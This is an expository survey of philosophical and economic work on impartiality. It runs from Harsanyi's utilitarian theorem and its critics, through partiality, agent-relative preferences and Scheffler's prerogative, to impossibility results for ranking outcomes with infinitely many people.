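Sen objected in 1976 that Harsanyi's theorem does not support utilitarianism, and Weymark later formalized the objection. The axioms of expected utility theory only restrict how a person ranks lotteries. We can represent such a ranking by a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, but any increasing transformation of that function represents it equally well. So we need a further premise to interpret the theorem's sum as a sum of welfare.

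Roemer's gamblers, Alicia and Bogdan, also illustrate this problem, since a planner who satisfied Harsanyi's premises would have to add up their money instead of their welfare.

The objection also affects the choice between (10, 10) and (4, 17). Suppose these numbers measure welfare and both people are cautious, so each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. A planner who gives their utilities equal weight then prefers (10, 10), whereas a utilitarian prefers (4, 17).

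Karni and Weymark avoid the objection by adopting the normative judgement that differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility are the gains and losses that matter. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) compares this kind of utility with one that the mathematician Franz Alt proposed in 1936. Alt's utility represents judgements about changes, such as whether moving from $b$ to $a$ is a greater improvement than moving from $d$ to $c$, and does not involve gambles. The paper proves a utilitarian theorem for each kind of utility and shows that the two kinds must coincide under the axioms of these theorems. If they do coincide, economists could learn how much people value changes by watching them gamble. But the paper identifies one of the axioms as strong, and anyone who thinks that the two kinds of utility can differ has to reject it.

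A defender of Harsanyi could reply that we can understand clearly how much better one outcome is than another only in terms of how much risk it would be worth taking to get it. That reply seems hasty, because a nervous investor and a bold one might agree about how much better their lives would be with twice the money and disagree only about whether to gamble for it. If we measure welfare by gambles anyway, the theorem yields utilitarianism partly because we chose that measure.

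### Diamond's fair lottery

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond rejected the premise that a planner's preferences must satisfy expected utility theory. Suppose that Bill and Phil have equal claims to the heirloom and that it can't be sold. Each son's utility is 1 if he gets it and 0 if he doesn't. An impartial planner is indifferent between giving it to Bill and giving it to Phil, so both options have a utility of 1 for her. A coin toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so she must regard the toss as no better than giving the heirloom to Bill. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Phil a fair chance.

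A planner who agrees with Diamond can still be impartial and respect Pareto conditions. She might add up the square roots of the sons' expected utilities, which gives 1 if Bill gets the heirloom for certain and 1.41 for the toss. But she would violate the axiom of *independence*, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change how they are ranked. Mixing "Bill for certain" with an even chance of "Phil for certain" gives the coin toss, while mixing "Phil for certain" with itself changes nothing. The planner is indifferent between "Bill for certain" and "Phil for certain", but she prefers the toss to "Phil for certain".

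The theorem's defenders can respond by counting the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. Losing a fair toss is arguably a different outcome for Phil than never having had a chance, and expected utility theory allows the planner to rank the two differently. But under the theorem her utility is a weighted sum of the sons' utilities, so if neither son cares how the decision was made, she can't care either. The response therefore works only if an unfair procedure is always worse for somebody in the group.

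Diamond's planner also faces a problem after the toss. If the coin lands heads, she has to choose between giving the heirloom to Bill and tossing again, and her reason for the first toss seems to favour a second one, and then a third. She can answer that Phil has already had his chance. That is sensible, but it makes the value of giving Bill the heirloom depend on what happened earlier. She could then include this history in the outcome, as the theorem's defenders suggested. Diamond's example therefore seems to show that a planner should not judge outcomes only by who gets what, but it is less clear that she has to give up expected utility theory.

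### The distinction between persons

Rawls objected more generally that a theory that adds up people's utilities "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A woman may reasonably accept an unpleasant hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because she gets the benefit herself. But if a planner makes one person suffer to spare another, nobody compensates the person who suffers.

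The Encyclopedia describes an innocent man whom the authorities frame for the greater good. Suppose he loses 100 units of welfare and each of 1,000 townspeople gains 0.2 because the conviction reassures them. Total welfare rises by 100. The man's interests count equally in this total, but he could still complain that the sum ignores his rights and that he would never have agreed to a system that allowed this.

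A planner who cares about distribution also needs some coherence, so Harsanyi's theorem does not necessarily support Rawls's point by requiring the planner's preferences to be as coherent as a single person's. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, gives an example with three outcomes for two people, (5, 9), (6, 6) and (6, 7). Someone might prefer (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) to (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses, and (5, 9) to (6, 7) because neither is equal and the total is higher. These preferences are circular, and respecting the distinction between persons does not make them more useful for deciding what to do.

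Rawls also cannot object to every uncompensated loss. Leximin ranks (10, 10) above (4, 17), so moving from the second to the first takes 7 units from one person to give the other 6. Any ranking that chooses between these outcomes favours one person at the other's expense. The objection is more convincing when it concerns the size of individual losses. The innocent man loses far more than anyone in the town gains, and the total rises only because there are so many townspeople. Enough small gains can always outweigh a large loss in a sum with equal weights, but not always under leximin.

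### One person or five

Taurek refused to add up different people's goods, which led him to recommend a coin toss between saving one drowning person and saving five. The Encyclopedia suggests that we can regard this refusal as a strong version of Rawls's claim. Others have proposed a *proportional lottery*, in which the lifeguard draws one of the six names at random and saves that person, along with anyone she can save at the same time. If each person's utility is 1 for surviving and 0 for drowning, the planner's utility with equal weights is the expected number of survivors.

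| Policy | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Pareto conditions alone cannot determine which of these policies is best, because the one person ranks them from top to bottom and each of the five ranks them in reverse.

Taurek would toss a coin however many people were on each side, even if the lifeguard could save a million people instead of one. He could reply that none of the million would lose more than his own life, which the one person would lose too. Still, if one person on each side makes the choice even, it is odd that adding a second person to one side would not change what the lifeguard does.

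The proportional lottery avoids this problem because each additional person improves their group's chances. It also gives each of the six the same 1/6 chance of having their name drawn. But one time in six the lifeguard lets five people drown to save one. If we think five deaths are worse than one, we need a strong reason to accept this risk, and that reason has to be that the one person is owed a chance.

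Diamond's kind of fairness gives some support to this idea, but less than we might expect. A planner who maximizes the sum of the square roots of people's chances would give the one person only a 1 in 26 chance. She values spreading chances around, but she also values each of the other five people's chances.

Another argument for saving the five is that everyone might have agreed to it in advance. If the six people don't yet know who will be swimming alone, and each is equally likely to be, a lifeguard who always saves the larger group gives each of them an 83 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 72 per cent under the proportional lottery and 50 per cent under the coin toss. All six would choose the first policy, so Strong Pareto is enough to favour it here without adding up utilities. Taurek can answer that the lifeguard meets people who are already in the water, and that one of them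 now has no chance under this policy. This answer is stronger if the six never had an opportunity to agree.

### When people care about one another

So far each person's utility has reflected only what happens to that person. Now suppose that Ann, Bob and Cal all want a single concert ticket, worth 1 to whoever gets it, and that Bob and Cal care about Ann as much as about themselves. If a planner adds up their utilities, giving the ticket to Ann scores 3, because each of them gets a utility of 1, while giving it to Bob or Cal scores only 1. The planner therefore gives Ann the ticket because the others care about her. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this kind of objection to utilitarianism "double counting".

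Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, proposes a condition that limits the effect. *Individual sovereignty* requires that if two lotteries differ only in what happens to one person, the planner must follow that person's preference. Mori assumes that each person's utility separates into a *self-regarding* part, which depends only on their own outcome, and a part that depends on what happens to others. He proves that the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the self-regarding parts. Other people's concern for Ann can affect how much weight she gets, but not what counts as good for her.

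The sovereignty condition applies only if one person's outcome can change without changing anyone else's. In Mori's example, three houses are allocated to three people, and nobody can move without displacing somebody else, so sovereignty has no consequences. Adding a fourth, vacant house restores the result. The heirloom case has the same limitation, because switching between giving the heirloom to Bill, giving it to Phil and selling it always changes what happens to both sons.

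To determine the weights, Mori assumes that each person cares at least a little about everyone else and accepts everyone's own view of what is good for them. The planner then sets Ann's weight to the geometric mean of the weights that all the people give her, including Ann herself. Mori shows that, with at least three people, this is the only rule that satisfies three conditions:

- *Independence of outside concerns*: when a choice affects only some people, the planner considers only preferences about what happens to those people.
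- *Unanimity*: if everyone has the same preferences, so does the planner.
- *Anonymity of preferences*: it makes no difference which person holds which preferences.

Relative utilitarianism violates independence of outside concerns. If Bob starts to care more about Cal, the range of Bob's utility changes, and normalising it changes how the planner compares Ann with Bob.

Mori's rule has a serious cost, which the following weights from his paper illustrate.

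| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Bob | Weight on Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Ann's preferences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In Bob's preferences | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| In Cal's preferences | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose a change would lower Ann's self-regarding utility by 11 and raise Bob's and Cal's by 10 each. Ann favours the change because, by her own weights, it is worth −11 + 10 + 10 = 9. Bob and Cal each favour it slightly because, by their weights, it is worth −11 + 10 + 1.25 = 0.25. But by the planner's weights it is worth −11 + 5 + 5 = −1, so she rejects a change that all three want. The rule therefore violates Strong Pareto, as Mori acknowledges.

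Anonymity of preferences also does not guarantee that the planner gives everyone equal weight. It requires her to ignore whether the person who cares about Ann is Ann or somebody else, whereas the Anonymity condition on welfare profiles requires her to ignore whose welfare is whose. Mori warns that a society that follows his rule inherits its members' prejudices. If people care less about members of some race or class, the planner will too, and someone with a large family or many friends may count for more than someone without them. Relative utilitarianism has the same problem. Mori suggests that we could read his rule as a description of how political systems compare people's interests. On that reading, the danger of prejudice is a reason to have courts and constitutions that do not simply follow people's preferences.

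A planner could instead put the self-regarding utilities on a common scale and give them equal weight, whatever people feel about one another. This would protect unpopular people and satisfy individual sovereignty, but it would sometimes overrule everyone. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal all agree that Ann's good should count double, perhaps because she has been ill. A change that gives Ann 10 and takes 6 from each of Bob and Cal is worth 20 − 12 = 8 to each of the three, but the planner would reject it because the unweighted sum is −2. When people care about one another unequally, a planner cannot always both respect their unanimous preferences and give each person's own good equal weight.

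## Partiality and preferences that depend on who the agent is

In 1793 the English political philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire from which a rescuer can save either Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who is about to write his novel *Telemachus*, or a chambermaid, but not both. Godwin would save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's own mother, because the book will benefit thousands of readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him asking "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'" to overturn the truth.

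In a later edition, Godwin changes the chambermaid to a valet and the mother to a father or brother. He argues that "I and another man cannot both be right in preferring our respective benefactors", because my benefactor cannot be both better and worse than the other man's. This assumes that preferring someone means judging that person better. A daughter could agree that Fénelon is worth more to the world and still prefer that her mother survive, while Fénelon's brother prefers that Fénelon survive. They need not be mistaken about anyone's worth. Their preferences are *agent-relative*, meaning that each refers to the person who has it. Preferences without such a reference are *agent-neutral*.

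Godwin's preference for Fénelon is agent-neutral, but he may not give everyone's good equal weight. He adds up the benefits to Fénelon's readers as a utilitarian would, but he also ranks Fénelon above the valet for his higher faculties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin*, he ties utility so closely to truth and wisdom that his view looks more like perfectionism, which values human excellence, than utilitarianism. If Fénelon's good counts for more because he is wise, Godwin violates Anonymity even though he doesn't favour anyone's relatives.

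### Williams's integrity objection

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought this kind of impartiality damages the person who adopts it. In *Against Utilitarianism*, he describes George, a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, the post will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family would gain and the research would go more slowly.

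Williams objects to the way utilitarianism reaches this verdict. It weighs George's opposition to these weapons as one project among everyone's. George's actions normally come from his convictions, but under utilitarianism he must set them aside whenever doing so would produce more utility overall. Williams considers this an attack on George's integrity, the connection between what he cares about and what he does.

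Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man saves his wife both because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such situations, he has had what Williams called "one thought too many".

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, replies that people who judge acts by their consequences don't have to think about consequences all the time. A tennis player obsessed with winning may win more often if he learns to enjoy the game for its own sake, though he would give up this attitude if it made him play worse. Railton's example in ethics is Juan, who does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about needier people, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have such relationships, and that those who try to save the world alone burn out. He would still seek to live differently if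 he thought his life was morally indefensible.

Frank Jackson argued in 1991 that even a dedicated consequentialist should concentrate on a small group of people, because this is the most efficient way for one person to do good. For example, a mother knows which foods make her own son ill, and would need a long time to learn as much about a stranger's son. Godwin himself conceded that in ordinary cases people should provide for their families first, as long as society has no better way of assigning responsibility.

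Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that Railton has misidentified the problem. They argue that a consequentialist's underlying disposition, as well as his conscious motives, spoils his friendships. Juan would leave Linda if their marriage no longer served the good. Railton anticipates that critics may find such a commitment too conditional, and says they must show that this particular condition would destroy the relationship. Most commitments have some conditions. A good friend, for example, might leave someone who turned out to be a murderer. But Juan's condition could fail through no fault of Linda's, because needier people came along, so the objection still has some force.

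Jackson and Railton explain why an agent with equal concern for everyone would often behave like a partial one, but their replies do not support giving anyone's good extra weight. In Godwin's fire, where the rescuer knows what is at stake, saving his mother would still have the worse outcome. A consequentialist could only add that people who can let their mothers die probably do less good in the rest of their lives.

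### Impartial rules that permit favouritism

Hooker distinguishes three levels of impartiality in morality. People can apply moral rules impartially, base each choice on equal concern for everyone, or use equal concern to assess the rules themselves.

He accepts the first but thinks the second is only sometimes appropriate. Someone guided only by equal concern would give away both kidneys and her heart if this saved three people. The director of the UN's food programme should care equally about everyone the programme could feed, provided she does not rob or defraud anyone to feed them.

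At the third level, equal concern may justify rules that allow or even require favouritism. Personal relationships are a large part of a good life and need partiality to survive. Suppressing partiality would also take continual effort, because every new generation would be born with the same inclination. Hooker thinks such rules would cover only a person's own resources, so a judge may not favour her cousin in a case. The rules would also limit favouritism, so that it would be wrong to give one's mother an extra minute of happy life rather than give a stranger an extra decade.

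The political philosopher Brian Barry calls impartiality in everyday choices *first-order* and impartiality in choosing the rules *second-order*. A rule that parents must look after their own children requires them to be partial in everyday choices, but it still has second-order impartiality if people can accept it without knowing or caring whose parents they will be.

Agent-neutrality is not enough for impartiality at the second level, where rules are assessed. Suppose one person assesses rules by how they affect the best songwriters, and another by how they affect sports stars, though neither person has any connection to either group. Both assessments are agent-neutral, but Hooker points out that neither shows equal concern for everyone. He once made a similar complaint about giving priority to the badly off, but withdrew it because he came to think that impartiality alone cannot settle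 which agent-neutral distinctions matter.

Defenders of partiality may also doubt that rules give the right reason for saving one's mother. Simon Keller argues that the reason comes from facts about her as an individual, and that the relationship only explains why those facts are reasons for her child in particular. Others locate the reason in the value of the relationship itself, or in the personal projects that give a person's life meaning.

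### Weights of concern

All these accounts of why partiality is justified are compatible with the same simple model of a partial agent. Let $w_j$ be person $j$'s welfare and let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that agent $i$ gives to it. The agent's utility is

$$U_i(w) = a_{i1}w_1 + a_{i2}w_2 + \dots + a_{in}w_n.$$

*A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* represents how much an agent cares about each person as a row of weights. The agent's weight on itself is always 1, so a completely altruistic agent has a row of ones, while a completely selfish agent has zeros for everyone else. In one example, a mother gives a weight of 1/2 to her partner and to each of her children, and 1/10,000 to each person outside the family.

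Suppose an agent gives a friend a weight of 0.5 and a stranger 0.1. Giving the friend 10 units of welfare is then worth 5 to the agent, and giving the stranger 30 is worth 3. With equal weights, the agent would prefer to give the stranger 30. Like the agent that counted its own welfare tenfold, this one violates Anonymity but satisfies Strong Pareto.

The model also limits partiality. In Godwin's fire, suppose the mother and Fénelon would each gain 40 from being rescued, and each of 1,000 readers would gain 0.1 from Fénelon's rescue. With equal weights of 1, saving Fénelon is worth 140 and saving the mother 40. A son who weights his mother at 0.5 and everyone else at 0.1 values her rescue at 20 and Fénelon's at 14, so he saves her. With 2,000 readers, he would value Fénelon's rescue at 24 and leave his mother in the fire. Anyone who thinks no number of readers could justify leaving her there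 has to reject the weighted sum.

A small weight on other people's welfare can matter a great deal when many people are affected. The *primer* gives an example with ten million rich people and ten million poor people. If a rich person gives 100 dollars to a poor one, the recipient gains about 100 times as much welfare as the donor loses. A rich person who weights everyone else at 1/1,000 would not donate, because she values the recipient's gain at only a tenth of her own loss. But she would favour a law that takes 100 dollars from every rich person and gives it to a poor one. If her own loss counts as 1, she values the law's net effect on everyone else at about 990,000. Someone who refuses to donate may therefore still give strangers some weight.

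### Why a permission is not a preference

In 1982 the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed an *agent-centred prerogative*, which permits people to give their own interests extra weight. A person may decline to bring about the best outcome unless the good lost by declining exceeds her own sacrifice by more than some multiple $M$. Simplifying slightly, if she can keep a benefit of $c$ or give a stranger a benefit of $b$, she may keep hers whenever

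$$b \le M c.$$

With $M = 5$, she may keep 10 units for herself even if a stranger would otherwise get 30. If the stranger would get 60, she must give up her 10.

An agent that weights its own good at 1 and strangers' good at 0.2 has the same threshold as Scheffler's agent, but it *prefers* keeping 10 for itself to giving a stranger 30. Scheffler's agent may do either, and doesn't have to prefer her own good.

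We also can't treat the permission as indifference. If permitted choices were always equally good in the agent's ranking, keeping 10 would be as good as giving 30 and as good as giving 40. By transitivity, giving 30 would then be as good as giving 40. But if both gifts cost her the same 10 units, the prerogative does not allow her to choose the smaller one. So no complete and transitive ranking can represent the prerogative by putting permitted options at the top.

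The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that the multiplier permits too much. If a man may keep 10 units when this leaves a stranger 40 worse off, the formula also seems to allow him to harm the stranger by 40 to gain 10. Scheffler could add a rule against harming people, but that rule would need its own defence.

Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, distinguishes permissions of this kind from duties to favour people close to us. Most people believe in both. They think someone may give two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger, and that someone who can help only one person may be obliged to help his sister rather than a stranger in greater need. People may also sometimes give up five units of their own happiness so that a friend gets one. Scheffler's formula does not cover that case, because it permits a worse outcome only to spare the agent a loss.

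Duties of partiality fit the model of weights better, but they can be unfair to outsiders. Lange describes three people who owe one another the same general duties, until two of them become friends. The third then loses out whenever one of the friends can help only one of the other two, even though the friends already benefit from their friendship. Defenders can answer that the friends owe each other more without owing the third any less, but the third still goes without if there is only one dose of medicine.

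### Preferences over positions in a world

Two fathers who each want "my child" to be safe have something in common, even though they want different children to be safe. Describing what they share requires ranking positions within outcomes.

*Rational Partiality and Objective Value* (Deigan 2019) starts from the principle that objective value should guide preferences, much as truth should guide beliefs. Objective value does not vary with anyone's perspective, so the principle seems to imply that a rational person should care only about what a possible world (a complete way things could be) is like, and not about which position in it is his. But suppose a father can rescue either his own child or two other children. The world where two children survive is objectively better, yet he prefers the world where his own child survives, and this does not seem irrational.

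Deigan argues that partiality can arise within a single world, so it cannot always be explained by saying that the world he prefers is objectively better. He would much rather be himself than Terry the Tyrant, an arbitrary example of the many real tyrants who have caused needless suffering. A ranking of worlds cannot express this preference, because both lives belong to the same world. A ranking of people cannot express it either, because in some other possible worlds he would rather be Terry. His preference must therefore rank pairs $(x, i)$ of a world $x$ and an individual $i$ in it, which philosophers call *centred worlds*. Harsanyi's observer also ranked pairs of this form.

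Deigan considers two readings of the claim that $(x, i)$ is better than $(y, j)$. It could mean that $x$ is better from $i$'s perspective than $y$ is from $j$'s, or that it is better to be $i$ in $x$ than to be $j$ in $y$. He adopts the second reading, on which it is objectively better to be the father whose child survives, so the father's preference is guided by objective value.

This explanation works well for Terry but less well for the father, who presumably rescues his child for the child's sake and not to occupy a better position. If the rescue would kill him, it is doubtful that being him would be better in the world where his child survives, but he may still prefer that world.

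If $v$ is a utility function for centred worlds, someone who knows that he is person $i$ can use $u_i(x) = v(x, i)$ to rank worlds in the ordinary way. The two fathers share $v$ but have different functions $u_i$ because they occupy different positions. So two people who each prefer their own benefactor need not disagree about anything, contrary to what Godwin thought.

### Parfit's two parents

People who share a centred preference can still make it harder for each other to get what they want. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described parents who each do what is best for their own children and thereby make things worse for all the children. For example, if each of two parents can give either 10 units of welfare to their own child or 15 to the other's, both children end up with 10 units instead of 15 when each parent favours their own.

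| | Second parent favours own child | Second parent helps the other's child |
|---|---|---|
| First parent favours own child | (10, 10) | (25, 0) |
| First parent helps the other's child | (0, 25) | (15, 15) |

The first number in each pair is the welfare of the first parent's child. Each parent's child gets 10 more if that parent favours it, whatever the other parent does. But if both parents favour their own child, each child gets 10, although each could have had 15.

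This can happen even if the parents care about each other's children. If each parent gives their own child a weight of 1 and the other's child a weight of $a$, they value favouring their own at 10 and helping the other's at $15a$, so they favour their own whenever $a$ is less than 2/3. Parents who weighted both children equally would each help the other's child and reach (15, 15).

Parfit concluded that common-sense morality defeats its own aims in such cases and needs revision. But the example does not show that parents should have equal concern for all children. Even when each parent favors their own child, both prefer that each child get 15 rather than 10, so they have reason to make a binding agreement. The agreement would also protect a parent if the other refused to help. If she weighted the children equally instead, she would still have to give the other child 15 and leave her own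 with nothing.

As with Ann, Bob and Cal, concern for others can lead people to agree to something that lowers total welfare. In the *primer*, two parents consider a toy that would benefit their child by 10 and cost each of them 9. Both care about the child as much as about themselves but not about each other. Each parent therefore values the purchase at 10 − 9 = 1, and the selfish child wants it too, although total welfare would fall by 8. If the parents gave each other a weight above 1/9, neither would want to buy the toy.

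### Discounting adversaries

Partiality can also lower someone's weight below a stranger's. Lange reports that some philosophers argue that we may discount the interests of adversaries. For example, you might be permitted to give one unit of happiness to a stranger rather than three to someone who was rude to you for no reason. In the model of weights, an agent that preferred this must give the adversary less than a third of a stranger's weight.

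Such an agent need not wish its adversary harm, and it satisfies No Malice as long as the weight it gives the adversary is not negative. A person who would give something up merely to see a rival suffer gives that rival a negative weight and violates No Malice.

Lange also discusses the challenge to this permission that discounting a bully's interests may not be partial at all. Perhaps the bully deserves less, in which case everyone should discount his interests. We can separate the two explanations by asking whether a bystander may discount the bully's interests as much as the victim may. The permission is agent-relative if only the victim may do so, and agent-neutral if everyone may. Even an agent-neutral permission conflicts with Anonymity, under which desert cannot affect how much a person's welfare counts.

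### Impartiality between persons

If Hurley is right to separate interpersonal from impersonal concern, the impartiality that governs how we should act is not found in rankings of outcomes. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes people's claims on one another as claims "to do and not to do, not to prevent or promote overall outcomes".

When a man could prevent five murders by committing one, his victim's claim not to be murdered is not simply one of six claims, where the aim is to respect as many as possible. That would be its status under a utility function that counts every murder equally.

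We could try to include the claim in the utility function by subtracting 10 for each murder the man commits himself and 1 for each murder by somebody else. Killing one person to prevent five murders by others then lowers utility by 10, while refusing lowers it by 5, so he refuses. But if he expects to commit two murders later unless he commits one now, killing now lowers utility by 10 rather than 20, so he kills, even though his present victim's claim is no weaker. To avoid this result, the larger penalty would have to apply only to murders he commits *now*, so his ranking would depend on the time as well as on who he is.

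A utility function that ranks one murder the agent commits below several murders by other people may give the verdicts Hurley wants. It makes the agent look partial to his own record, though he may treat every potential victim alike. Conversely, an agent whose utility function satisfies Anonymity and Strong Pareto may violate anyone's claims whenever this leads to an outcome it ranks higher. If Hurley is right, no condition on how an agent ranks welfare profiles can guarantee that it treats people impartially. The agent would also need limits on what it may do to people to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

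## Where a complete impartial ranking fails

Hurley doubts that ranking outcomes is enough for impartiality. In some cases, an impartial agent cannot even produce a complete ranking. Anonymity and Strong Pareto are compatible when every outcome contains the same finite group of people and the agent knows what its choices will lead to. They can conflict when there are infinitely many people, and they do not tell the agent how to rank outcomes that contain different numbers of people. They also may not help the agent choose when it cannot foresee most consequences of its actions.

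### Ramsey's case against discounting

In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey argued that an impartial ranking should ignore when people live. He called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later welfare, that is, to give it less weight because it comes later. In *Problems for Impartiality*, Russell (2022) shows how quickly discounting adds up. At 1 per cent a year, a harm to 99 people today is as bad as the same harm to 100 people next year, and worse than the same harm to 2 million people in a thousand years.

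Some discounting is harmless, but the reasons for it don't support giving a later person's welfare less weight. If future people are richer, a sandwich does them less good, but an agent that measures welfare directly already accounts for this. We also know less about distant effects, but the probabilities should reflect this uncertainty, and reducing the utilities as well would count it twice.

If we follow Ramsey and there is no last generation, we cannot rank outcomes by total welfare. The total is infinite whether everyone has welfare 1 or everyone has welfare 2, although the second outcome is clearly better.

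### Shifting everyone by one place

Suppose we number people by the integers. Everyone from person 0 upwards has welfare 1, and everyone else has welfare 0. Now suppose each person instead has the welfare of the person one place before them.

| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| After the shift | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |

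Person 0 is worse off and nobody else's welfare changes, so by Strong Pareto the second outcome is worse. But the shift is a permutation, so by Anonymity the two outcomes are equally good. No ranking can satisfy both conditions. This conflict cannot arise in a finite group, because a permutation leaves total welfare unchanged, so if one person is worse off, someone else must be better off.

*Hare on Infinite Worlds* (2016) describes a similar problem from a book by the philosopher Caspar Hare. He argues that a benevolent and rational person prefers one outcome to another if the people in the two outcomes can be paired so that somebody in the first is better off than their partner in the second and nobody is worse off. Suppose a world contains one person for every integer, positive and negative, and each person's welfare equals their number. If we pair each person with the next one up, everyone's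 partner is better off by 1, so a benevolent and rational person would have to prefer this world to itself. One could avoid this by caring about people only if the world turns out to be finite, but Caspar Hare considers this too fragile a basis for benevolence.

### Permuting finitely many people

One natural response is to weaken Anonymity to *Finite Anonymity*, which requires indifference only to permutations that move finitely many people and so does not apply to the shift. But Goodman and Lederman cite a 2003 proof by the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra that no utility function satisfies both Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity if there are enough possible welfare levels.

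An example with only two welfare levels shows why. Suppose infinitely many people are each labelled with a different fraction between 0 and 1, and every such fraction is used. For any real number $x$ between 0 and 1, let $A_x$ be the outcome where people with fractions below $x$ have welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. Let $B_x$ be the same outcome with one more person raised to 1. By Strong Pareto, $B_x$ is better than $A_x$.

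Now take a larger number $y$. Infinitely many people have welfare 1 in $A_y$ but 0 in $A_x$. By Finite Anonymity, it makes no difference which extra person has welfare 1 in $B_x$, so we can suppose it is one of these people. $A_y$ is then better than $B_x$ by Strong Pareto. A utility function $U$ would therefore have to satisfy

$$U(A_x) < U(B_x) < U(A_y) < U(B_y).$$

As with leximin, this is impossible because every real number between 0 and 1 would need its own separate interval of utilities.

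Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings without a utility function exist. But later results show that nobody can explicitly describe one that satisfies both conditions, so an agent could not use such a ranking to make decisions.

Finite Anonymity also captures only part of Ramsey's point. Some economists compare infinite outcomes by adding up welfare generation by generation and checking which running total eventually stays at least as high as the other. Under this "catching up" rule, an outcome in which generations 1, 3, 5 and so on have welfare 1 is better than one in which generations 2, 4, 6 and so on do, only because the fortunate generations come slightly earlier. The rule satisfies Finite Anonymity, but its rankings still depend on when people live.

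### Permutation Invariance and the gaps it leaves

Goodman and Lederman prefer Permutation Invariance, which requires a ranking of two outcomes to stay the same when we permute both in the same way. In infinite populations, this condition is weaker than full Anonymity and logically independent of Finite Anonymity. It excludes the catching-up rule because it covers permutations that move infinitely many people.

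It is consistent with Strong Pareto, but the philosopher Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that no complete ranking satisfies both. To see this, number people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider three outcomes:

- *Evens*: people with even numbers have welfare 1, and the others have 0.
- *Odds*: people with odd numbers have welfare 1, and the others have 0.
- *Fours*: people whose numbers are multiples of four have welfare 1, and the others have 0.

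Swapping person 1 with person 2, person 3 with person 4, and so on turns Evens into Odds and Odds into Evens. If the ranking is complete, Permutation Invariance therefore implies that the two outcomes are equally good, by the same argument as when two people swap welfare levels. Similarly, swapping person 1 with person 4, person 3 with person 8, person 5 with person 12, and so on shows that Odds and Fours are equally good. By transitivity, Evens and Fours are equally good. But persons 2, 6, 10 and so on are better off in Evens than in Fours, and nobody is worse off, so Evens is better by Strong Pareto.

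Goodman and Lederman keep both conditions and give up completeness. The ranking they study adds up how much each person gains or loses between two outcomes. The outcome $w$ is at least as good as $v$ exactly when

$$\sum_{x} \bigl(w(x) - v(x)\bigr)$$

comes to the same value in whatever order we add the terms, and this value is zero, positive or positive infinity. The shift changes the total by −1, so it makes the outcome worse. If the gains and losses are both infinite, as they are between Evens and Odds, the result depends on the order of adding, and the outcomes remain unranked.

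Goodman and Lederman prove that these gaps cannot be filled if there are only two welfare levels, because any ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance makes only comparisons that theirs already makes. The result extends to outcomes with any finite number of welfare levels if we add a condition they call *Quasi-Independence*. It requires that if $w$ is at least as good as $v$, this remains true when we average each person's welfare in both outcomes with their welfare in the same third outcome. This is a substantial assumption because it rules out giving weight to equality. However, if a single outcome may contain infinitely many welfare levels, a more complete ranking satisfies all three conditions.

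### Risk in an endless future

Russell sets these technical problems aside and argues that impartiality also conflicts with attractive principles about risk. He uses "impartiality" for a claim about which outcomes are better, so parents may still be right to favour their own children.

In his first example, a hazardous substance threatens two planets. It will eventually decay and make people suffer, and the later it decays, the more generations will suffer. If we leave it alone, generation 1 suffers on both planets with probability 1/3, generations 2 and 3 with probability 2/9, generations 4 to 7 with probability 4/27, and so on. If we bury it, one planet chosen at random escapes harm. On the other planet, the suffering starts one stage later and lasts twice as long.

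| Generation | A person's risk if we leave it | A person's risk if we bury it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| 4 to 7 | 4/27 | 1/9 |
| 8 to 15 | 8/81 | 2/27 |

Burying the substance lowers the risk for everyone who will ever live, which seems to make it better. But it does not change how many people suffer. For example, if generation 1 would have suffered on both planets, generations 2 and 3 suffer on one planet instead. If everyone counts equally, burying the substance is certain to turn out just as badly as leaving it. So we have to give up at least one of three things: impartiality, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone better prospects, or the principle that an option is at least as good if it is sure to turn out at least as well.

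The expected number of people who suffer is the sum of everyone's risks. If it were finite, lowering every risk would reduce it, but here it is infinite whether or not we bury the substance. Giving up completeness does not help either. Only finitely many people suffer in any possible outcome, so the corresponding outcomes are also equally bad in Goodman and Lederman's ranking.

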